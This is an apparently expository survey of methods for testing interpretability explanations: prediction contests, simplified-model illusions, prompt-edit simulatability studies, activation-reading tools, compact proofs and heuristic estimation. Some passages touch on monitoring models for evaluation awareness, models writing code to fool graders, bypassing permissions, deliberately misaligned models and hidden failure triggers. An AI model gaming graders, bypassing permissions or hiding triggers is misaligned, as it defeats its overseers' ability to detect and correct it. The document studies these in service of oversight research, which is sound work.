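*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in predicting a model's behaviour on difficult mathematics. Contestants receive a problem that the model solves correctly and must predict whether it can also solve altered versions, such as a geometry problem with different side lengths. Their systems can examine the model's internals. The final test uses 30 unpublished problems, and the organisers run every entry on their own servers, so nobody can adjust a method after seeing the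 test problems. In trials on a sample of problems with one 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier that reads activations was right 58% of the time and one based on the model's confidence 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were about 7.5 and 10 percentage points respectively. An explanation of how the model solves these problems would have to beat the confidence-based classifier to show that it improves the predictions.

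### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

An explanation leaves out most of what happens in a network, and details that make no difference on familiar inputs can matter on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Then they simplified the attention head in the second layer and compared the simplified network's predictions with the original's.

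One simplification kept only the four most important dimensions of the vectors that determine where the head attends. The simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets, but often disagreed with it on unfamiliar ones, where the original was still almost perfect. The main dimensions seem to record coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. This is often enough for familiar strings, but others require finer distinctions. An analyst who trusted the simplified version would have expected the original network to make more mistakes than it did.

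Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that had the opposite effect. They made the head put all its attention on the position with the highest score, much like a program that selects a single match. This version agreed with the original on unfamiliar arrangements, but was slightly more accurate on strings nested more than ten deep. At these depths, the original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but gave other brackets so much that it answered wrongly. A program that finds the most recent unmatched bracket would therefore fail to predict some of the network's errors.

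The researchers found a similar gap in networks trained on Java code. They simplified one head at a time and tested the networks on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplifying a head that behaved like an induction head had the largest effect. When the next character belonged to a name that had already appeared in the code, 75% of the network's correct predictions stayed the same in Java, but as few as 61% did in the other languages. The researchers found no clear gap for more deeply nested Java code, possibly because other clues in human-written code help to identify the right bracket.

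Building the simplified network from a wider range of inputs might help, but the simplification could still discard a feature that is weak in the activations and important only in rare cases. The simplified network must therefore be tested on new inputs, even if it matches the original perfectly on the inputs already used.

### Deriving an input that misleads the model

An analyst can also use an explanation to construct an input on which the network should fail. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) does this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, after studying how the model places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model estimates how many characters it has written since the last line break, compares this with the usual line length, and starts a new line if the next word won't fit. Several of the attention heads involved attend to the previous line break, which marks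 where the count should begin.

The researchers examined what these heads do in other kinds of text. In records of changes to computer code, the heads sometimes attended to the symbols "@@" instead of the previous line break. These symbols separate parts of the record, so starting the count from them can make sense. This suggested that "@@" might also disrupt the count in ordinary prose, where it has no such meaning.

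The researchers tested this on a passage in which the next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit on the line. The model originally gave a line break a probability of 0.79. They then inserted "@@" without changing the length of the line, so a line break was still correct. The heads attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the break reliably. Inserting "@@" also caused errors when they asked the model directly which of two lines was longer.

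Almost any odd insertion might disrupt a model's predictions, so Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 other pairs of characters in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. The few pairs that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols from code, and pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. This control makes the result much better evidence for the mechanism than the "@@" example alone.

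The explanation was enough to predict that "@@" would interfere, but not by how much. The prediction came from studying the heads on code. An analyst who had studied them only on ordinary prose and labelled them "count characters since the last line break" would have had no reason to try "@@".

Other models might not make the same mistake. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports that many open models also track their position in a line, but in different layers and with varying success. Gemma 2 9B predicted 78% of the line breaks in a test, while GPT-2 models predicted 12% to 20%. The first two layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku already contain an accurate count, but in the open models T-Tech examined, the information was never clearest that early. T-Tech did not test whether "@@" misleads any of these models.

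## Checking whether an explanation helps a reader predict

Researchers can use a mechanism to predict a network's behaviour even if the written explanation of it helps nobody. Huang and colleagues used scores calculated from Llama 3's activations to predict which of its answers would be right, and no one had to read an explanation. Testing an explanation requires giving it to readers and checking whether their predictions improve.

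Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a good explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do when the input changes. They called this standard counterfactual simulatability. For example, if an explanation attributes a model's answer to a professor's opinion quoted in the prompt, the reader should predict that deleting the quotation will change the answer. Anyone can test this prediction by running the edited prompt.

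### Comparing two readers

Suppose a reader with an explanation predicts whether each of 200 edits will change a model's behaviour, and half of them do. The reader gets 160 right, or 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A second reader sees the same prompts, answers and edits without the explanation and gets 158 right, or 79%. The explanation's contribution, or uplift, is therefore one percentage point, and nearly all of the first reader's advantage over guessing came from the prompts, answers and edits.

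| | Right without explanation | Wrong without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right with explanation | 148 | 12 |
| Wrong with explanation | 10 | 30 |

Even the one-point uplift is uncertain. The explanation corrected 12 predictions and made 10 correct ones wrong, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √22 / 200, or 4.6 percentage points. If the readers disagreed equally often in a larger test, distinguishing a one-point uplift from zero would take over 4,000 edits.

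The two readers also need to be equally capable. If the reader is a language model, the analyst can easily ensure this by running the same model twice. The edits should be hard to judge from the prompt alone, because if the second reader already scores 99%, even an excellent explanation can improve on that by at most one percentage point.

### Finding behaviours and measuring their causes

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues ran this comparison on behaviours that they had found in ordinary use. One of them involves this JavaScript function:

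```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma 3 27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names, `max` and `min`, may have caused the error. If so, renaming them should prevent it. After the researchers renamed them `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

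Their system, CHIVE, finds and investigates such cases automatically:

1. It runs the model 30 times on each prompt. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt, and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it.
3. Opus tests possible causes by editing the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways. After each edit, the model responds 30 more times, and another language model uses the same question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
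4. A judge model checks how well the experiments support the explanation that Opus has written.

Each investigation costs one or two dollars. The researchers turn its experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and drop claims in between. This gap reduces the effect of chance on the labels, since a rate near 50% measured on 30 responses has a margin of error of about 18 points.

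The labels come only from the measured rates, so they remain valid even if Opus's explanation is partly wrong. The false claims are plausible because they describe edits that Opus thought were worth testing. For Gemma, the researchers balanced true and false claims and removed those with vague causes, several simultaneous changes or results they could not reproduce, which left 1,294 of 4,433 claims.

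### Three tools for reading activations

The readers in this experiment were language models, which estimated the probability that each claim was true. One version saw only the claim and the transcript, meaning the original conversation with the model's response. The others could also make up to five requests to one of three tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
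- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to turn activations into text and another to reconstruct the activations from that text.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features, each with a short label.

The table gives the AUC-ROC for telling true claims from false ones, where 0.5 is guessing.

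| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved any reader's predictions, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. The researchers also found no improvement when they studied a smaller Qwen model, or when they had Claude Fable 5 optimise each tool's instructions overnight. When they varied the number of requests or the amount of text per request, the difference from the transcript-only reader stayed between −0.012 and +0.004.

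Whether an explanation helps can also depend on the reader's ability. In a separate experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the confident, specific predictions in the explanations were often wrong.

### Why the tools did not help

The tools did influence the readers. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The reader had to estimate the probability that Gemma would stop recommending it if the prompt said that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so the reader correctly concluded that the reminder would make no difference and lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

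In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting for an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's text described Gemma as thinking of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the reader wrongly lowered its estimate that changing the default would matter, from 0.56 to 0.32.

The tool outputs usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The autoencoder's text explicitly stated the causal link in only three of 479 cases where the edit changed the behaviour. Less direct clues appeared in 47% of these cases and 30% of those where the edit had no effect, but they added almost nothing to what the reader could infer from the transcript.

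All three tools tended to make Opus predict that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones. These changes would mostly cancel out in a single overall score.

### The case for using them anyway

These results seem to conflict with earlier tests in which the same kinds of tool were useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, found that agents with a natural-language autoencoder were better at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves unusual concepts in a model's activations, which stand out because they do not appear in the prompt. The causes that CHIVE finds are already in the prompt, so the tools have nothing unusual to reveal.

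Some researchers value these tools more for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them. To examine this, Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models only descriptions of four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with their autoencoder. For every behaviour, each model's first three guesses included the published cause in at least six of ten attempts. An investigator could therefore have thought of these causes without the tool, but four cases are too few to show that this is usually true.

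Karvonen and colleagues also point out that their test is only a proxy. Anyone who can run the model can check the effect of a prompt edit directly, but Anthropic often uses the tools on questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model believed it was being evaluated. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may also have clearer internal representations than the simple mistakes CHIVE mostly finds.

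Claims about what a model believed can still imply a prediction. The claim that a model considered it legitimate to bypass its permissions is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them without that belief. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive evidence. They also want published investigations to separate what the tools revealed from what the transcript already showed.

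Anthropic's interpretability team is nevertheless moving towards such tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team had shifted from its long-term goal of fully explaining how models work to research that could help with safety within 18 months. Full explanation has proved difficult, and turning a model's internal activity into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

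One reason for Anthropic's shift is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is, according to Lindsey, much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If transcripts become less informative as a result, people who read only transcripts will be able to predict less, and tools that read activations will have more room to help. The CHIVE results do not rule this out, since they come from smaller models and mostly simple behaviours.

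### What this means for circuit accounts

The three tools read activations and do not trace how one component affects another, so the CHIVE results are not evidence against role diagrams, causal models or programs. A good circuit account describes the kind of connection missing from the tools' output. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that readers may need this information to predict the effect of an edit, but the activations may already contain enough information, which better tools could extract.

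A reader given a circuit explanation would still have to predict better than a reader given only the transcript. For the `randomNum` error, a narrative saying that certain heads attend to "max" and "min" would add little, because a reader of the code can already guess that the names matter. The narrative would be more useful if it helped the reader predict which other names cause the error. Gemma also makes the mistake with `upper` and `lower`, but usually not with `multiplier` and `offset`.

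The CHIVE test would have to allow some activation patching, because circuit analysts usually depend on it. Karvonen and colleagues did not let readers patch activations, since patching can come close to running the edit whose result the reader has to predict. Analysts could instead patch on other prompts beforehand and then freeze the explanation, as in any held-out test. An attribution graph of the original prompt would also be acceptable, since building one doesn't require running the edited prompt.

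### A reader who has only the explanation

An analyst who predicts from their own explanation may draw on knowledge they never wrote down. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that avoids this problem, though it covers scientific hypotheses rather than neural networks. The researchers take a mechanism from a published paper, such as one that slows a chemical reaction, and use it to generate data. An AI agent studies the data and writes a hypothesis about the mechanism.

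A separate language model, the interpreter, then receives the hypothesis but not the data. It gets descriptions of pairs of conditions that differ in one respect, and estimates the probability that the outcome will increase, decrease or stay the same. The researchers know the right answers because they know the mechanism. For comparison with the agents' scores, they also test the interpreter with the true mechanism, a mismatched hypothesis or no hypothesis.

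| What the interpreter received | Correct on easy tasks | Correct on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations and numbers | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism, in words only | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Best agent's hypotheses | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| Mismatched hypotheses | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No hypothesis | 16.7% | 16.8% |

The first two rows show that a correct explanation can be less useful for prediction when it leaves out the equations and numbers. The interpreter's error rate was about 3% with them and 12% to 17% without them.

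The last row is a poor baseline, because random guessing among three outcomes would give 33%. Mismatched hypotheses are a stronger baseline, and most agents scored below it on the hard tasks. This is partly because agents failed to produce a valid hypothesis for 11 to 86 of the 300 tasks, which the researchers scored as if there were no hypothesis.

Xie and colleagues also score the interpreter's probabilities:

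penalty = −average of ln(probability given to the correct outcome)

An interpreter that always gave each of the three outcomes a probability of one third would have a penalty of 1.10. With the best agent's hypotheses, the penalty was 0.93 on easy tasks and 1.32 on hard ones. On hard tasks, the interpreter would have done better on this measure by ignoring the hypotheses and giving the outcomes equal probabilities.

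An analyst could adapt the design to a circuit narrative as follows:

1. Freeze the narrative and remove any terms that might help a language model recall a published circuit. Xie and colleagues similarly replaced terms that might reveal the source of a mechanism.
2. Write pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, including some on which rival explanations disagree.
3. Give the reader the narrative and the inputs, but not the network or the analyst's data. Ask for the probability that the network's preference for a given answer will rise, fall or stay about the same.
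4. Repeat this with no narrative, and with a narrative in which an important claim has been reversed.
5. Run the network and compare the scores.

If an analyst inserts "Mary had a good day" into the indirect-object sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary, a reader without a narrative might expect the extra mention to make "Mary" more likely. A reader given the narrative that the model rejects repeated names should expect the opposite, and the logit difference did fall when Wang and colleagues tried this. This circuit is too famous for a fair test with a language model as the reader, because the language model has probably seen descriptions of it. Networks compiled from new programs would be better, and giving readers the program itself could show how well they can predict with a correct explanation.

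This kind of test also avoids the main weakness of comparing a narrative with a published one, because a reader can predict well from an accurate account even if it contradicts the experts.

### Judging whether a solution is robust

Contestants in the AIMO Interpretability Challenge use internal data from a model that solved a problem correctly to predict whether it will also solve changed versions of that problem. They don't have to write an explanation. Štefánik and colleagues write each problem as a short program that calculates the answer from inputs such as the side lengths of a triangle, so they can generate any number of new versions with known answers. A solution counts as not robust to a type of change if the model gets most of the changed versions wrong.

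The organisers planned to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December 2026, but the only results so far seem to be from early trials, in which simple classifiers scored 58% and 69%.

The contest also needs a baseline that predicts from the model's identity alone. The test set covers at least eight models, and some may be robust much more often than others. Štefánik and colleagues say that contestants will have seen every type of model in the test set beforehand, so a method could score above 50% by recognising the model, without learning anything about how the model solved the problem. The organisers plan to report results separately for each model, which would help to reveal whether a method does this.

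The rules allow contestants to use weights, activations and token probabilities however they like, so a winning classifier could be as hard to understand as the model itself. The same problems could also be used to test explanations. A contestant would write an explanation of how the model solved a problem, and two equally capable readers would predict whether the solution is robust. Both would see the problem, the model's solution and the type of change, but only one would see the explanation.

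## Turning an explanation into a proof about the network

Even if a reader predicts the network's behavior correctly on many inputs, it might still behave differently on one that nobody tried. A proof can rule this out because it covers every input. For a very small network, running every input is already a proof. A network that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. With ten numbers there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁸, and checking them all at a billion per second would take 36 years. Four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 give about 6.3 × 10¹⁸.

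*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations to shorten this check. It grades an explanation by how much computation the resulting proof takes and how close the proof's guaranteed accuracy is to the network's real accuracy.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

The analyst writes a checking program, or verifier, that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a number. This number must never exceed the network's true accuracy, even if the explanation is false. Otherwise an analyst could get a perfect score by writing "this network is always right". Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used a verifier with four steps:

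1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, find a margin by which the right answer's logit is sure to beat every other logit in the idealised network.
3. Find the most that the differences between the idealised and real networks could take away from this margin.
4. Count the inputs whose margin survives. The real network must get these right, so their share is a lower bound on its accuracy.

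If the margin is 5 and the differences can reduce it by at most 3, the real network is right. If they could reduce it by 6, the verifier counts the input as an error, although the network may well get it right. The explanation saves time only if it lets the verifier handle many inputs at once in steps 2 and 3.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP layers, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The explanation has three parts:

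- The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number one below it.
- It copies what it attends to, raising the logits of those numbers.
- The order of the numbers barely matters, and neither does the direct path that carries the last number to the output without passing through the head.

On the list 62, 62, 62, 63, the head should give 63 about 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or 53%, of its attention. With twenty 62s and one 63, the share would be 15%. *Using the probabilistic method to bound the performance of toy transformers* says that such networks can wrongly answer 62 on this kind of list.

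Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, including these:

| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Also reduce the attention scores to their main pattern | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |

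The last column counts the free values still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the structure used in the proof is right.

The second strategy works because a head's output is a weighted average of what it copies. Roughly speaking, the network must get the list 5, 12, 40, 7 right if it gets certain simpler lists right. These are all the lists that keep 40 as the largest number and 7 as the last, and use at most one of the other numbers, such as 5, 5, 40, 7 and 12, 40, 12, 7. The proof therefore takes about four million times less computation than running every input. It gives no guarantee for 4.7% of inputs, though the network answers nearly all of them correctly.

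The third strategy uses the explanation of attention. A number ten below the largest gets roughly 230,000 times less attention, so the verifier can assume the worst about what the head copies from such numbers without weakening the bound much.

The guarantee also depends on how the verifier combines worst cases. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two parts. They are 0 and 10 in one case and 10 and 0 in another, and the second part can vary by 1 either way, so the lead is never below 9. A verifier that minimises each part separately gets 0 − 1 = −1, because it mixes two cases that can't occur together. If it first moves the second part's average for each case into the first part, it gets 10 − 1 = 9. Without this step, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

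Shorter proofs generally used more of the explanation and left fewer dimensions unexplained. The copying step was the hardest to shorten, and Gross and colleagues suspect this is because they don't know how the weights carry it out. Among proofs of the same type that rely on the main pattern in the attention scores, the guarantee tended to be tighter when that pattern described the network more faithfully. Gross and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because it comes from one simple task.

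### Why small errors add up

The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Replacing the product with its main pattern causes little error. Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying, which takes less computation, but the worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, making the guarantee worthless.

A proof that allows for the worst case can fail even when the network is almost certainly right. Suppose a network has 100 unrelated errors, each equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1. Their total is typically about 1 in size, but in the worst case it is 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the errors will almost certainly not change the result, but the proof fails because it must allow for a total of 10. To do better, an analyst would have to prove that the errors mostly cancel, and there may be no short reason why they do.

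Depth makes this worse, because if each layer could triple an error, ten layers could multiply it by 59,049. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) list noise, exponential growth with the number of layers, and writing the formal proofs automatically as open problems for compact proofs. Better automatic provers would help with the writing, but they can't find a short proof if none exists.

### The dispute over group multiplication

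The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form what mathematicians call a group. Doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement in the group. Researchers have trained small networks to take two rearrangements and output the result of combining them, and have disagreed about how the networks do it.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network turns each of the two rearrangements into a matrix, multiplies the matrices and converts the product back into an answer. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues (2023) concluded that neurons test whether the answer belongs to a set, such as the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to third place. Each neuron is nearly inactive if the answer is in the set, and otherwise favours answers outside it. Stander and colleagues needed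 extensive effort to work out why the two accounts differed, and called it "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that both accounts correctly describe single neurons but leave out how the neurons work together. The matrix account doesn't explain how the neurons multiply matrices. The set account is consistent with many different weights, including some that would make the network perform badly.

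Their own account starts from a small set of points that the matrices swap among themselves, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron handles one pair of points, so a complete circuit needs at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. This explains both earlier observations about single neurons. It also explains why networks learn one kind of 4 × 4 matrix more often than another, because the second kind needs ten points and therefore 100 neurons.

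The researchers then built verifiers from the set account and the point account and ran them on 100 networks:

| Verifier | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Set account | 0% | – |
| Point account | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The point account is faster because its idealised network treats all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements alike, so checking one pair is enough. The average guarantee was 50.4%, but guarantees were near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Many of the failures were networks that don't fit the account, for example because some pairs of points had no neuron. Among the 55 networks with no visible departures from the account, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

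A guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, because the analyst may have written an overly pessimistic verifier. The set account scored 0% even though it makes several true observations. A tight guarantee is much stronger evidence in favour, though a rival account might achieve one too. The researchers found the reverse with causal interventions. When they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the set account cannot fit, the results still pointed in the direction that had seemed to support the account.

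### A bound for an MLP layer

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to an MLP layer. They studied the pizza networks, which add two numbers by averaging their positions on a circle and doubling the angle. Earlier researchers had confirmed the doubling by running every input, but hadn't explained how the layer does it. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral:

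∫ ReLU(cos(θ + φ)) × cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2θ − γ), with φ running from −π to π

Here θ is the angle of the midpoint, γ is the angle of a candidate answer, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is largest when γ is twice θ, as the algorithm requires. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve.

The verifier uses only the weights to calculate how far the rectangles could be from the true area on any input. In the main network, this error bound was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. The explanation therefore captures some of what the layer does, but the bound is too loose to guarantee the network's answers. One reason is that an excess of area in one place partly cancels a shortage next to it, and the researchers had no way to account for this without a lot of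 computation.

They also found that the pizza account is incomplete. The clock formula explains more of the variation in the network's logits than the pizza formula does (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). Each neuron also responds weakly at twice its main frequency, and this second signal helps most when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, where the pizza signal disappears. An analyst who predicted errors from the pizza formula alone would overestimate the network's weakness on these pairs.

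### Guarantees that a circuit matches its network

Other researchers have tried to guarantee that a circuit matches the full network, without saying what the circuit computes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verification tool that either proves that a network and its circuit give outputs within a set tolerance of each other on every image in a small region around the originals, or reports that it can't. The search for a circuit removes a component only if the tool can still prove this without it.

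| Image set | Ordinary circuits that matched throughout the region | Average size, ordinary / proven | Time, ordinary / proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.2 s / 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.3 s / 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.1 s / 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 180 s |

All the proven circuits matched and were only slightly larger. Hadad and colleagues applied the same idea to the values that replace everything outside the circuit. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation held up across a whole range of replacement values in only 33% to 63% of cases.

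They also showed how a circuit can look minimal when it isn't. Suppose three components output x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network combines them with XOR. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a smaller circuit that works.

These guarantees cover only small image networks and images close to the chosen ones. Current verification tools can't handle the largest models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee, that the search will return the same circuit after a limited number of edits to the dataset. This establishes that the circuit is stable but doesn't explain what it does.

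### What each form needs first

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe compact proofs as a way to evaluate any causal-mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it. Some forms of explanation need much more work than others before a verifier can use them.

| Form | What the analyst must add |
|---|---|
| Role diagram | what each part computes, how it combines its inputs, and a limit on the effect of everything left out |
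| Narrative | the same, plus exact meanings for phrases such as "attends more to larger numbers" |
| Causal model | which activations stand for each value, and how far the real ones can stray |
| Program | which weights carry out each line, and how far they can stray from it |
| List of heuristics | how strongly each rule supports every answer, including the wrong ones |

Programs and causal models are closest to being usable in a proof because their rules are already exact. Michaud and colleagues proved that their binary adder program is correct, but a compact proof also has to establish how closely the network follows the program.

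### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on the largest of four numbers, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must allow for every way parts of a network might interact, even by coincidence. Proving that no pattern exists is often very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though treating the digits as random suggests it.

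ARC proposes heuristic explanations, in which one assumes no pattern exists unless someone has pointed one out. For the 100 unrelated errors above, such an explanation would give a total of about 1 instead of 10. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Gabriel Wu, 2024) applied this approach to the task of finding the largest number. According to ARC, the estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

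ARC grades such explanations by adding the surprise of what they assume to the surprise of what they leave unexplained, both measured in bits. Its example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that outputs "true" in all 256 cases.

| Explanation | Taken for granted | Left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true three quarters of the time | 1 | 106 | 107 |
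| The last gate is an OR, and one half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since aimed to estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as random sampling can with the same computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains why this could matter for rare failures. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate its probability, while estimating each condition separately would need about three million. However, the explanations are meant for an algorithm to use and could be as large and hard to read as the network itself.

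In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues reached this goal for networks with random weights. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their method beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, and its advantage was larger for rarer events. But untrained networks contain none of the learned mechanisms that circuit analysts want to explain.

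For trained networks, someone must first find the structure. Matolcsi, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, argues that an explanation of limited size must devote its detail to the behaviour that matters most, and that nobody knows how to do this. A reply from the side of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that ARC's newer plan no longer needs this step. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the plan, which is to detect structure as training adds it and pass it to the estimator. *ARC's research agenda*, a 2026 critique, calls parts of the mathematics strong but questions the case for safety.

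ARC's doubts about proof fit the evidence, since even for a transformer with one attention head, the guarantee became much weaker when the proofs got shorter. But an estimate offers no protection against a pattern that nobody has found. If someone hid a trigger that makes a network fail on certain inputs, an estimator that missed the trigger could give a failure rate near zero. A sound verifier might give a useless bound for the same network, but it could not certify that the network is correct on those inputs.
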